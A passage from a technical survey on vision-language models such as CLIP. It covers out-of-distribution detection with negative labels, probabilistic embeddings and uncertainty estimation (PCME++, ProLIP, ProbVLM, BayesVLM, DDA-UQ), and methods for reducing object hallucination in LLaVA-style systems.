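| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 71.8% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Average of eight models | 77.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

NegLabel's WordNet words help little because the method picks words far from every listed label, so it would probably discard "viceroy". The siblings supply the similar words that NegLabel leaves out, and they let the image-text models beat the image-only classifiers. The comparison may slightly favor the image-text models, since GPT-5.4 also helped the annotators, who kept only photos with an identifiable class. Classes that GPT-5.4 can name may therefore be overrepresented.

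The last column shows that the stronger models' embeddings can separate most of these photos when given the right names. This is evidence against the idea that similar classes have text embeddings too close to tell apart, at least for recent models. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the choice of negative labels is the bottleneck. But a real list can't contain only the right 522 names. It needs thousands of others, some of which will match familiar images. The FPR95 on these photos was about 59% with 20 to 40 siblings per class, and it rose to 60.9% when the researchers used all the siblings that ten runs of GPT-5.4 produced, about 74 per class. Better lists would therefore recover only part of the 45-point gap.

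Siblings also help much less with images unlike the classes on the list. The next table gives the average FPR95 of the eight models on several collections. The first column uses ordinary softmax confidence at a logit scale of 100, which the paper calls MCM.

| OOD images | Confidence | WordNet negatives | Siblings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 41.8% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| Places | 58.7% | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% |
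| Textures | 55.3% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% |
| NINCO | 60.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

WordNet's words work best for plants and scenes, siblings for the mislabeled photos, and the two together for NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. A user who doesn't know what kind of images to expect should probably combine the two. The figures for Places and Textures deserve little weight because so many of those images show listed objects.

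Fi-ImageNet-1k is an extreme test by design, because the people who checked photos for ImageNet mistook every image in it for an example of a listed class. An FPR95 of 51% on such photos doesn't mean that a user's detector will accept half of all unfamiliar images. The collection also has only 655 images, so chance alone can shift a result by about two percentage points, and the difference between SigLIP 2 and OpenCLIP in the siblings column means little.

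### Does web pretraining make "unfamiliar" meaningless?

CLIP has probably trained on many photos of viceroys. It may also have trained on some of the test photos, since the annotators of Fi-ImageNet-1k used reverse image search to look for exact copies online. One could therefore object that everything in these benchmarks is familiar to the model, so they no longer measure what OOD detection was meant to measure.

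Miyai and colleagues define OOD by the user's list of classes, not by what the model has seen, so someone who counts monarchs needs viceroys rejected even if the model has seen viceroys. This definition leaves open whether good results on well-known things carry over to things that rarely appear on the web, such as a new machine part. Negative labels seem especially likely to depend on exposure, because CLIP must connect the unlisted object with some word. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They divided a set of satellite images and a set of textures into listed and unlisted classes and measured the near-OOD AUROC with ViT-B/16. MCM reached 71.9% on the satellite images and 61.8% on the textures, while NegLabel reached only 65.9% and 55.0%. Lack of exposure may not be the only cause of the low scores, since one surface can have several of the qualities that texture names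 describe.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the effect of exposure more directly, but only for image-only classifiers. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved detection on NINCO, and the gain did not differ substantially between the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21k contains and those it lacks. If the models had simply recognized the unlisted classes from pretraining, the gain should have been larger for the classes it contains. A similar test of CLIP would require knowing which classes were rare in its training data, which OpenAI has not released.

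### New classes or all wrong answers?

The other dispute is whether a detector should reject only images that fit no label (new-class detection) or every image the model gets wrong (failure detection).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 images fit one of the model's labels, and the model labels 630 of them correctly and 270 incorrectly. A perfect new-class detector rejects the other 100 images and accepts all 900, so 30% of the accepted answers are wrong. A perfect failure detector rejects those 100 images and the 270 mislabeled ones. Anyone who acts on the labels needs the failure detector, but a biologist looking for new species needs the new-class detector, because a failure detector would also reject known species that the model mislabeled.

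Which score performs better depends on which images count as ones to reject. In Yang and colleagues' tests of image-only networks, the largest logit was slightly better than softmax confidence at detecting the new classes of ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%. When misclassified ImageNet photos also counted as images to reject, softmax confidence was better, with 86.9% against 84.1%. The largest logit ranked the new classes no lower than softmax confidence did. Its small advantage came from giving higher scores to misclassified ImageNet photos, which a failure detector should score low.

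CLIP shows a similar conflict, since ordinary confidence is much better than MCM for detecting the model's own mistakes. To catch both kinds of error, a user could reject an image if either score falls below its own threshold.

A drawback of failure detection as a benchmark is that the images a detector should reject depend on the model's mistakes. The test therefore differs between models, and a change in the score may reflect a change in accuracy. New-class detection divides the images the same way for every model. Reporting both results, along with accuracy, avoids having to choose between the two benchmarks.

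### Measuring difficulty with CLIP

Researchers can measure how far OOD collections are from the ID images instead of dividing them into near and far by judgment. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) does this with CLIP embeddings. It computes four distances for each collection and groups the collections into near, mid and far. Three distances compare only images, and the fourth uses the largest cosine between an image and the names of the listed classes. The paper then uses these groups to test image-only classifiers.

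The three image distances ranked the collections similarly with three different CLIP encoders, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The image-text distance was unstable across encoders, so the researchers never use it alone. A collection's group depends on the ID images. For example, a collection of house numbers is in the mid group when the ID images come from CIFAR, but in the far group when they come from TinyImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes.

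Using such distances to rate the difficulty of a test for CLIP itself would be circular. If CLIP places viceroys next to monarchs, the distance marks them as hard, and CLIP will almost inevitably do poorly on them. Similar classes that CLIP places far apart would be marked as easy, even though they are objectively difficult to distinguish. Image distances also depend on style, so sketches of an unlisted dog breed might count as farther away than photos of an unrelated object.

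SSB avoids this by grading difficulty by the distance between classes in WordNet. These grades predict how CLIP-type models perform. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models with ordinary confidence, the average FPR95 was 78% on the hard half and 67% on the easy half, even though more of the images in the easy half show listed objects.

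## Probabilistic embeddings for ambiguous images and captions

CLIP turns the captions "a photo" and "a brown dog catching a red frisbee" into two unit vectors. The first caption fits almost any picture and the second fits few, but a single point cannot represent this difference. A probabilistic embedding represents it by adding a spread around the point.

The spread of an embedding can reflect ambiguity in the input, called aleatoric uncertainty, or a lack of relevant training data, called epistemic uncertainty. The caption "a photo" stays vague however much data the model trains on, but more training data would reduce the model's uncertainty about a clear picture of a new machine part.

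Neither is the same as being OOD, since even a clear photo of something CLIP knows well may fit no label on the list.

### One marked match among many

COCO, a standard dataset of captioned photos, marks a caption as correct only for the photo it was written for. According to an audit cited in *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* (Chun, 2023), this wrongly counts as mismatches 88.2% of the images that fit a given caption and 72.1% of the captions that fit a given image. CLIP's pretraining has the same problem, because for each image its loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong.

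Suppose three nearly identical photos of a snowboarder come with three nearly identical captions. All nine photo-caption pairs fit, but the dataset marks only three of them as matches. A model that cannot tell the photos apart does best by giving each pair a match probability of one third. With point embeddings, it can do so only by moving the captions away from the photos, which makes an ambiguous match look the same as a poor one.

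### A distance that includes the spread

Chun's model, PCME++, turns each image and each caption into a Gaussian distribution. One output of the encoder gives the mean, a vector of length 1, and another gives a variance for every dimension. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the means and $\sigma^2$ for the variances, the distance between image v and text t is

$$d(v,t) = \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_v - \boldsymbol{\mu}_t \rVert^2 + \sum_{i}\big(\sigma_{v,i}^2 + \sigma_{t,i}^2\big)$$

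This is the average squared distance between a random point from one distribution and a random point from the other. A sigmoid turns it into a match probability:

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(a\,d(v,t) - b\big)}$$

Training adjusts a and b along with the encoders. As in SigLIP, every pair in the batch is a separate yes-or-no question.

In a two-dimensional example with a = 5 and b = 4, photo A has mean (1, 0) and photo B has mean (0, 1), each with a variance of 0.02 in both dimensions. Two captions share the mean (0.8, 0.6), but one is specific and the other is vague.

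| Caption | Variances | Distance to A | Match with A | Distance to B | Match with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.50 | 82% | 0.90 | 38% |
| Vague | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.74 | 57% | 1.14 | 15% |

In the formula for probabilistic embedding models, extra spread lowers a caption's probability of matching each image, although diagrams of these models often show a vague caption as a large oval that covers many images.

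Training increases the variances when the match labels are inconsistent. For the snowboarders, the loss is lowest at a match probability of one third, which corresponds to a distance of 0.94 with these values of a and b. If the means are 0.40 apart, variances that add up to 0.54 bring the distance to 0.94, so the captions can stay close to the photos. An extra loss term keeps the variances from shrinking to zero.

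Chun tested this on artificial points from three classes, 30% of which could randomly count as either of two classes. After training, the average variance was 3.05 for these ambiguous points and 1.68 for the others. With the Wasserstein distance, a common alternative, the averages were 2.80 and 2.69. That distance uses the difference between the two spreads instead of their sum, so training makes them equal rather than small.

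### What the spread adds to image search

Chun started from OpenAI's CLIP models and fine-tuned them on COCO. The table shows the percentage of searches whose top result was labeled as a match, averaged over searches for images and searches for captions.

| Image encoder | CLIP, untuned | Tuned with CLIP's loss | PCME++, means only | PCME++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 40.3 | 53.0 | 55.2 | 55.1 |
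| ViT-B/16 | 42.7 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 46.4 | 45.9 | – | 64.3 |

PCME++ outperforms CLIP's loss, but it does just as well without variances. The variances help slightly more on ECCV Caption, which adds many of the correct image-caption matches missing from COCO, and they raise the main ranking score there by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

Ambiguity may explain little of the large gap in the last row. Chun had chosen the learning rate and other settings for the smaller ViT-B/32, and tuning the ViT-L/14 with CLIP's loss made it slightly worse. PCME++ was at least more robust to those settings. It also did better when Chun shuffled half of the training pairs, scoring 45.5% against 41.4% for CLIP's loss, although DECL, a method designed for mismatched pairs, scored 46.8%.

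Search results got worse as the spread of the query's embedding increased, so a search engine could use the spread to warn users that the results may be poor. Part of this drop is an artifact of COCO's labels, because a vague caption fits many images but only the labeled one counts as correct.

PCME++ did not improve zero-shot classification. Chun trained PCME++ and a model with CLIP's loss on the same web data. On ImageNet with 80 templates, PCME++ reached 34.2% accuracy and the model with CLIP's loss reached 35.5%. Dropping the templates with the widest spread raised PCME++'s accuracy to 41.8%, but Chun used the test labels to choose the number of templates separately for each of the 1,000 classes. With the same number for every class, accuracy stayed at 34.2%.

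### Pretraining with a spread

ProLIP applies the idea at the scale of CLIP. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes training it from scratch on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of about a billion web images with captions. Each encoder reads one additional token, whose output gives the variances. This adds 0.3 to 0.6 million parameters, compared with 20 to 40 million for the extra layer in PCME++.

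Because the means have length 1, their squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine. Chun and colleagues use this to rewrite the PCME++ distance as a similarity:

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(v,t) = \cos(\boldsymbol{\mu}_v, \boldsymbol{\mu}_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\big(\sigma_{v,i}^2+\sigma_{t,i}^2\big)$$

ProLIP puts this number into SigLIP's loss in place of the cosine.

Under this formula, the image's own variances lower its similarity with every label by the same amount in zero-shot classification, which cancels in the softmax. The photo's estimated ambiguity therefore has no effect on ProLIP's confidence in the label. Only the labels' variances matter. Each label's variance lowers its similarity by the same amount for every image, which puts vague names at a disadvantage. If one label's total variance is 0.01 higher than another's, its similarity is reduced by 0.005 more, or half a logit at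 a scale of 100.

The next table compares models that Chun and colleagues trained on the same data, each on 1.28 billion image-text pairs with a ViT-B/16.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average of 38 tasks | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.2% | 57.1% | 53.4% |
| SigLIP | 67.4% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| ProLIP | 67.8% | 57.9% | 53.0% |

The differences are small enough that another training run might change the models' order. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a spread for each embedding at this scale without losing accuracy. With ten times as much training, ProLIP reached 74.6% on ImageNet, compared with 73.5% for a CLIP model trained on the same number of pairs.

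Converting existing models worked less well. A ViT-L/16 from SigLIP fell from 80.5% to 79.4%, and a ViT-H/14 trained on the DFN collection fell from 83.4% to 79.4%. Changes to the architecture may explain part of the drop.

ProLIP reads at most 64 text tokens. LongProLIP, a 2025 extension, raises the limit to 256. In early tests, tuning on long texts alone considerably reduced accuracy on ordinary zero-shot tasks.

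### The inclusion loss

A general caption should include a specific one, in the sense that "bird" applies to everything that "blue bird" does. Training on matches alone did not reliably produce spreads that fit this idea, so Chun and colleagues added a second loss. For two distributions with densities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it uses the quantity

$$H(1 \subset 2) = \log\int p_1(x)^2\,p_2(x)\,dx \;-\; \log\int p_1(x)\,p_2(x)^2\,dx$$

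which should be positive if distribution 2 includes distribution 1. The loss pushes H up in two cases. The caption should include its image, and an input with 75% of its tokens masked should include the complete input.

For two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and means that are D apart, the integrals give

$$H = \log\frac{s_2}{s_1} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2s_1^2+s_2^2}{s_1^2+2s_2^2} + D^2\left(\frac{1}{2s_1^2+s_2^2}-\frac{1}{s_1^2+2s_2^2}\right)$$

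With $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 3$ and the same mean, H is 0.83, as intended. If the means are 10 apart, the narrow distribution lies almost entirely outside the wide one, but H rises to 4.65. The sign of H depends only on which distribution is wider. Swapping the two distributions only flips that sign, so the test cannot be negative in both directions, although Chun and colleagues write that it is when neither distribution includes the other.

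In practice, the loss trains ProLIP to give captions a wider spread than images, and masked inputs a wider spread than complete ones. The matching loss has to keep the means close together.

The paper's finding that texts are more uncertain than images comes more from the inclusion loss than from the data. In a smaller experiment without that loss, the average variance was 0.33 for images and 0.07 for texts. Adding the loss, which requires captions to include their images, reversed the order, to 0.008 for images and 0.23 for texts.

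### What ProLIP's spread tracks

As expected, short captions such as "film series" have a wider spread than detailed ones. Chun and colleagues also used HierarCaps, which describes each image at four levels of detail, such as from "water sports" to "kite surfer in the air on top of a red board". The more general caption had the wider spread in 90% of the comparisons between neighboring levels.

For images, a wide spread means that many different captions could fit. For example, a caption for a photo of a book on a white background might give the title, describe the product or just say "book", but the photo is easy to classify. On ImageNet, photos with a wider spread were therefore classified correctly more often, with a correlation of +0.98 between spread and accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation was −0.98. Values this extreme almost certainly come from averages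 over groups of images, but the directions are clear. If the ImageNet photos with the widest spread were sent to a human reviewer, most would be easy ones.

The spread also increases only slightly when images are damaged. Covering the middle 10% of each ImageNet photo raised the average spread from 0.0148 to 0.0153. An attack that altered the pixels in a single step cut accuracy from 72.9% to 20.0%, but raised the average spread only from 0.0147 to 0.0149. After 40 steps the average spread reached 0.0190, but by then accuracy had fallen to 2.5%.

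The spread helped little in choosing templates. Dropping the vaguest ones improved ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1 points. A method that also fits the template weights to five labeled images per class gained one point. For the black-footed ferret, it gave half the weight to "a photo of my {label}", because many of ImageNet's ferret photos show pets.

### Adding ambiguity to a frozen model

*ProbVLM* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2023) avoids retraining the encoders by attaching a small three-layer network to each frozen one. Each network takes an embedding and predicts a distribution around it, with a separate parameter for how heavy the tails are. Training aims to make the center of the distribution reproduce the original embedding and to make the embedding of the matching caption or image likely under the distribution.

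The predicted spread estimates how ambiguous an image or caption is. To estimate uncertainty from limited knowledge as well, the method runs the small network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and measures how much the predicted centers differ. This second estimate covers only the added network, since CLIP itself stays fixed.

As a side effect of the second training goal, part of the predicted spread serves only to bridge the modality gap between images and texts, so only differences in spread between inputs indicate ambiguity.

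Upadhyay and colleagues describe the results as well calibrated, but they do not measure ECE. They sort searches into levels by uncertainty and check whether the top result is right less often at higher levels. The ideal rank correlation between uncertainty level and accuracy is −1. The table shows the correlations for CLIP with ProbVLM trained on COCO.

| Test set | Searching for captions | Searching for images |
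|---|---|---|
| COCO | −0.99 | −0.30 |
| Flickr photos | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Flowers | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Birds | −0.60 | −0.89 |

Search results are usually worse when the uncertainty is higher, though this pattern is less clear for image searches on COCO itself. The uncertainty doesn't improve the results, which still come from CLIP's original embeddings. It did help choose a model for a dataset without labels. Among three tuned CLIP models, the one with the lowest average uncertainty was the best on three of four datasets and the second best on the fourth.

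### Ignorance in the last layer

Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, estimate ignorance directly. Training settles on one set of weights, but other weights might have fitted the data almost as well. Their method, BayesVLM, asks how much the embeddings would change under those other weights:

1. Take 327,000 image-text pairs and measure how fast the training loss rises as the weights in the last layer of each encoder move away from their trained values.
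2. Describe the plausible weights with a Gaussian that is wide where the loss hardly rises. This is called a Laplace approximation.
3. Pass each input through the encoder. The Gaussian over the weights becomes a Gaussian over the embedding, which is wider if the input has features that were rare in the sample.
4. Compute the average and variance of each cosine, and turn them into label probabilities.

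With $V_v$ and $V_t$ for the total variances of the two embeddings, the average cosine is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_v\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_t}{\sqrt{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_v\rVert^2+V_v}\;\sqrt{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_t\rVert^2+V_t}}$$

ProLIP subtracts the spread, whereas BayesVLM divides by it, so the image's spread does affect BayesVLM's confidence. If the variances are 20% of the squared lengths for the dog photo and all three labels, every cosine is divided by 1.2. This is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1.2 and lowers confidence in "dog" from 95% to 91%. An image with rarer features would get a higher temperature. The variance of the cosine lowers confidence further.

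The next table gives the ECE, in percent, for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. The middle column uses one temperature fitted on ImageNet.

| Dataset | No scaling | Temperature scaling | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Food | 3.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 5.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Human actions | 11.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
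| SUN397 (scenes) | 8.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

BayesVLM has the lowest error on every dataset, though only narrowly for human actions. Baumann and colleagues used labeled ImageNet images to choose one of its settings, as they did for the temperature. But the negative log likelihood averaged about 1.02 for both BayesVLM and a single temperature, so the probabilities BayesVLM gives to the correct labels are no better overall.

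The same paper has the most direct evidence on whether learned ambiguity can improve calibration. Baumann and colleagues took a pretrained PCME++ model and computed its label probabilities first from the means alone and then with the variances, using the formula above. Including the variances lowered the average ECE over the seven datasets from 12.5% to 6.7% and hardly changed accuracy. They report that it also helped ProLIP in most cases. For PCME++, they did not compare the variances with a fitted temperature, which might have removed the same overconfidence.

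### Unfamiliar or ambiguous?

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, use point embeddings and estimate uncertainty from where an image lies among the others. Their method, DDA-UQ, describes the image embeddings of each class with a Gaussian and computes two numbers for a new image. The first is the negative log of the image's density under all the Gaussians together, which is high where few images lie. The second is the entropy of its class probabilities, which is high for images that lie between classes.

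A one-dimensional example shows why both are useful. Suppose "dog" is centered at 0 and "wolf" at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Image | Negative log density | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At 0, a typical dog | 1.6 | 0.00 |
| At 2, halfway to "wolf" | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| At −5, far from both | 14.1 | 0.00 |

The image at −5 looks like neither a dog nor a wolf, but its entropy is almost zero because it is clearly closer to "dog" than to "wolf". Entropy measures ambiguity between the listed classes, while density indicates how unfamiliar an image is relative to the images that define the Gaussians, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty.

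A small network, trained on labeled images, combines the two numbers with the image embedding to predict whether CLIP's label is wrong. The Gaussians keep adjusting to the unlabeled test images. In an ablation on Caltech101, adding the two numbers raised the AUROC for finding errors from 88.1% to 92.8%, and the other parts of the method brought it to 95.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested ProbVLM, BayesVLM and ViLU, which trains a network to predict errors from the embeddings alone. The table gives the AUROC for detecting when CLIP ViT-B/32 predicts the wrong label.

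| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 80.8% | 78.3% | 76.4% |
| ProbVLM | 78.7% | 81.2% | 74.1% |
| BayesVLM | 81.5% | 83.5% | 71.3% |
| ViLU | 89.5% | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| DDA-UQ, adjusting to test images | 92.4% | 90.5% | 85.9% |

The paper calls the first row MCM, but it is probably ordinary confidence, because the ImageNet figure is close to Dong and colleagues' result for ordinary confidence and far above their result for MCM. ProbVLM and BayesVLM do not consistently beat the first row. This is unsurprising for ProbVLM, since a photo that many captions could describe can still be easy to classify.

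The two best methods on ImageNet, ViLU and DDA-UQ, learned from examples of CLIP's mistakes. ViLU lost its advantage on the drawings and toys of ImageNet-R. DDA-UQ kept most of its advantage, but it had seen test images from ImageNet-R. The comparison also needs repeating because two of the other baselines each have the same AUROC and FPR95 on ImageNet and on a distorted version of it, which suggests a copying error.

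For OOD detection with the ImageNet labels, DDA-UQ reached an AUROC of 95.1% on textures and 96.1% on scenes, compared with 77.4% and 85.3% for the MCM baseline. This version has an advantage over MCM because it estimates its Gaussians from the whole test set at once. The figures are also hard to interpret because the texture and scene datasets overlap with ImageNet's classes.

### A range instead of one probability

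Credal prediction expresses ignorance as a set of plausible probability distributions. Such sets usually require training many models. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, derive one from a single model and its logits:

1. Choose a number α between 0 and 1, such as 0.1.
2. Add the same constant t to one label's logit on every labeled training image.
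3. Find the lowest and highest t at which the correct labels are still at least α times as likely as they were originally.
4. Apply these two shifts to a new image. The results are the lower and upper limits for that label's probability.

Suppose a classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 84% on each of 100 images, and 84 of them show dogs. With α = 0.1, the logit for "dog" can fall by 0.55 or rise by 0.63, so the probability can range from 75% to 91%. With 1,000 images and the same proportion of dogs, the range is 81% to 86%. The width of the range therefore reflects how much data supports the probability, as it should for a measure of ignorance.

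It does not reflect whether the new image resembles that data. If the original probability of a label is p, each limit is

$$\frac{p\,e^{t}}{1-p+p\,e^{t}}$$

and t is the same for every image. The range therefore contains no information about the image beyond its ordinary softmax probabilities.

Hofman and colleagues apply the method to CLIP and report OOD detection that is competitive with ways of building credal sets that need much more computation. Any such detector would still give the dog and truck photos from the first section the same probability range for "dog".

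## What the encoder's signals add to generative multimodal systems

Many systems that describe images or answer questions about them use the image encoder of CLIP or a similar model. They write free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, and sometimes mention objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. CLIP's similarity score can help catch this error, but most of these systems don't compute it.

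### How the image reaches the language model

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears in most of the experiments below, has three parts:

1. CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 24 by 24 patches and outputs a feature vector for each, 576 in all.
2. A small network, the connector, converts each vector into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model reads the 576 vectors together with the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

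Connectors differ between systems. InstructBLIP's connector condenses the whole image into 32 vectors. *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) tested InstructBLIP alongside LLaVA-1.5.

LLaVA-1.5 leaves out CLIP's text encoder, and with it the cosine similarities and the logit scale. Temperature scaling changes only the logit scale, so calibrating CLIP's label probabilities this way would not change LLaVA-1.5's answers. Those answers have their own probabilities, from the language model's softmax over its vocabulary, which need to be checked separately. Getting CLIP's score for an answer requires a separate run of both CLIP encoders.

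Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, call LLaVA's design early fusion. In late fusion, image features enter at layers inside the language model. In native fusion, a linear step converts the image patches and the whole model is trained from scratch, so it has no pretrained encoder to provide a score.

Contrastive encoders are still common in open models. Among 2025 models, Google's Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses one based on SigLIP 2. If a developer trains the image encoder further, its features may no longer match those of the original text encoder, so a separate check should use the original versions of both encoders.

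### Choosing sentences by similarity

CLIP-guided decoding, which Deng and colleagues introduced, uses the similarity score while the language model is writing. By default it keeps three candidate texts and works as follows:

1. For each candidate, sample three possible next sentences from the language model.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every new sentence with the image.
3. Score each extended candidate by combining its similarity with its likelihood.
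4. Keep the three best candidates and repeat until they are complete.
5. Output the candidate with the highest score.

With $\mathbf{v}$ for the image embedding, $\mathbf{t}_i$ for the embedding of sentence i, n for the number of sentences so far and $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token, the score is

$$F = (1-\alpha)\,\ell + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_i)$$

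The default α is 0.99, so the choice among the sentences the language model generates depends almost entirely on their similarity to the image. Suppose one candidate has an average log-probability of −0.2 and an average cosine of 0.26, and another has −0.5 and 0.28. Their scores are 0.255 and 0.272, so the method selects the second, although it is less likely under the language model. At this setting, a lead of 0.01 in cosine roughly offsets a likelihood 2.7 times lower for every token.

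To test whether giving similarity this weight is justified, Deng and colleagues had three models describe 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from NoCaps, whose photos include objects that COCO lacks. They marked a sentence as hallucinated if it named an object missing from the image's annotations. Similarity generally separated these sentences from the correct ones better than the language model's own likelihood did. Its advantage was largest late in the description, where the models mention absent objects most often and likelihood works worst. Likelihood was also higher on COCO, which developers often use for training, than on NoCaps, while similarity differed less between the two.

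The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of COCO images. Greedy decoding, the baseline, always picks the most probable next token. The similarities come from SigLIP unless the table lists another model.

| Method | Descriptions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.7% | 13.1% | 3.8 |
| Guided, one candidate | 37.7% | 9.9% | 7.1 |
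| Guided, three candidates | 29.7% | 8.1% | 19.1 |
| Guided by LLaVA's own CLIP model | 32.8% | 8.8% | – |
| Three candidates, likelihood only | 45.1% | 13.3% | – |

The last row shows that the extra sampling does not explain the improvement, since choosing among nine options per step by likelihood does not help. A small part of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions, as the guided ones were about 4% shorter and covered 79.0% of the objects present, down from 81.3%. The method also takes five times as long as greedy decoding.

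### Why LLaVA's own encoder can correct it

Oddly, LLaVA-1.5 improves when the same CLIP model that supplies its image features is also used to check its sentences. Deng and colleagues suggest that training the combined system weakens some of the original vision ability. *NoLan* (2026) offers a related explanation. It found that when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates on questions about whether an object is present, the CLIP encoder's features usually contain the right answer. This places the fault in the language model, which may predict a fork next to a plate whether or not the photo shows one.

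*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. Given one sentence naming an object in the image and another naming an absent object, CLIP chose correctly 83.3% of the time. LLaVA reached 91.3% on yes-or-no questions from the same benchmark.

The two results are compatible because *NoLan* examined only LLaVA's failures. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, and LLaVA gets 913 right and CLIP 833. CLIP could be right on 70 of LLaVA's 87 mistakes and wrong on 150 of the questions LLaVA answers correctly. It would then give the right answer in 80% of LLaVA's failures but still be less accurate overall. CLIP is therefore more useful as a check on LLaVA's answers than as a replacement, and a system that always used CLIP's answer would be less accurate than LLaVA alone.

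### Captions that mislead CLIP

CLIP sometimes prefers a caption that mentions an absent object to a correct one. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* with a benchmark called OHD-Caps. It has 1,500 test images, each with one correct caption and 27 altered by GPT-4. In 21 of these, GPT-4 inserted one to three absent objects, which it chose from random objects, common objects and objects that often appear with those in the picture. In the other six, it removed objects from the caption or changed details such as colors.

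A model gets an image right only if it scores the correct caption higher than all 27 others. Random choice would succeed 3.6% of the time.

| Model | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 19.0% |
| DFN ViT-L/14 | 32.9% |
| SigLIP, largest version | 39.6% |
| BLIP-2, image-text matching | 48.7% |

Liu and colleagues blame the pretraining task, in which the wrong captions are usually so different that CLIP can reject them without checking every object.

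The scores are low partly because CLIP must get all 27 comparisons right to pass on an image. If the comparisons were independent, 94% accuracy on each would produce a pass rate of about 19%. The comparisons overlap, so CLIP's accuracy on each one may be lower than 94%, but a 19% pass rate does not mean that it usually scores the false caption higher. Some captions with an object removed are also still true, just less complete. CLIP-guided decoding involves an easier choice because its candidates are usually different sentences rather than near copies.

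The remedy is to train CLIP on such near copies. Liu and colleagues used 16,000 images and added the altered captions to the denominator of the contrastive loss, so that the model learns to score the correct caption above them too. Two further loss terms train the model to score the correct caption above every wrong one by a minimum margin, and to do the same for the altered captions, which are still partly right, over the captions of other images. The ViT-B/32 rose from 14.3% to 82.5%, and the altered captions alone account for all but about two points of that gain. A version of the ViT-L/14 for larger images rose from 23.3% to 88.8%.

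GPT-4 wrote the training and test captions using the same procedure, so the models may have partly learned to recognize GPT-4's edits. The larger model also became less accurate at ordinary classification, falling from 76.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet and from 52.4% to 43.6% on traffic signs.

A generative system is a better test of the repair. Liu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the repaired encoder and asked it whether particular objects were in NoCaps images. Half of the objects were present. In the version that trains only small additions to the language model, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.6%. The reported figures imply that accuracy rose from 61% to 80% on absent objects but fell from 92% to 85% on present ones, so LLaVA answered "yes" less often with the repaired encoder.

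Free-form descriptions improved much less. The share that mentioned an absent object fell only from 58.2% to 56.8% on COCO and from 33.4% to 30.1% on another benchmark. CLIP-guided decoding cut the COCO share by 15 percentage points without changing the encoder. Better image features apparently do little to stop a language model from adding likely but absent objects unless a later step checks the sentence.

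### Uncertainty in the image features

The image features may also contain warning signs that a system could use without a text encoder. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that LLaVA-1.5 made more errors about which objects were present when the images had more noise added.

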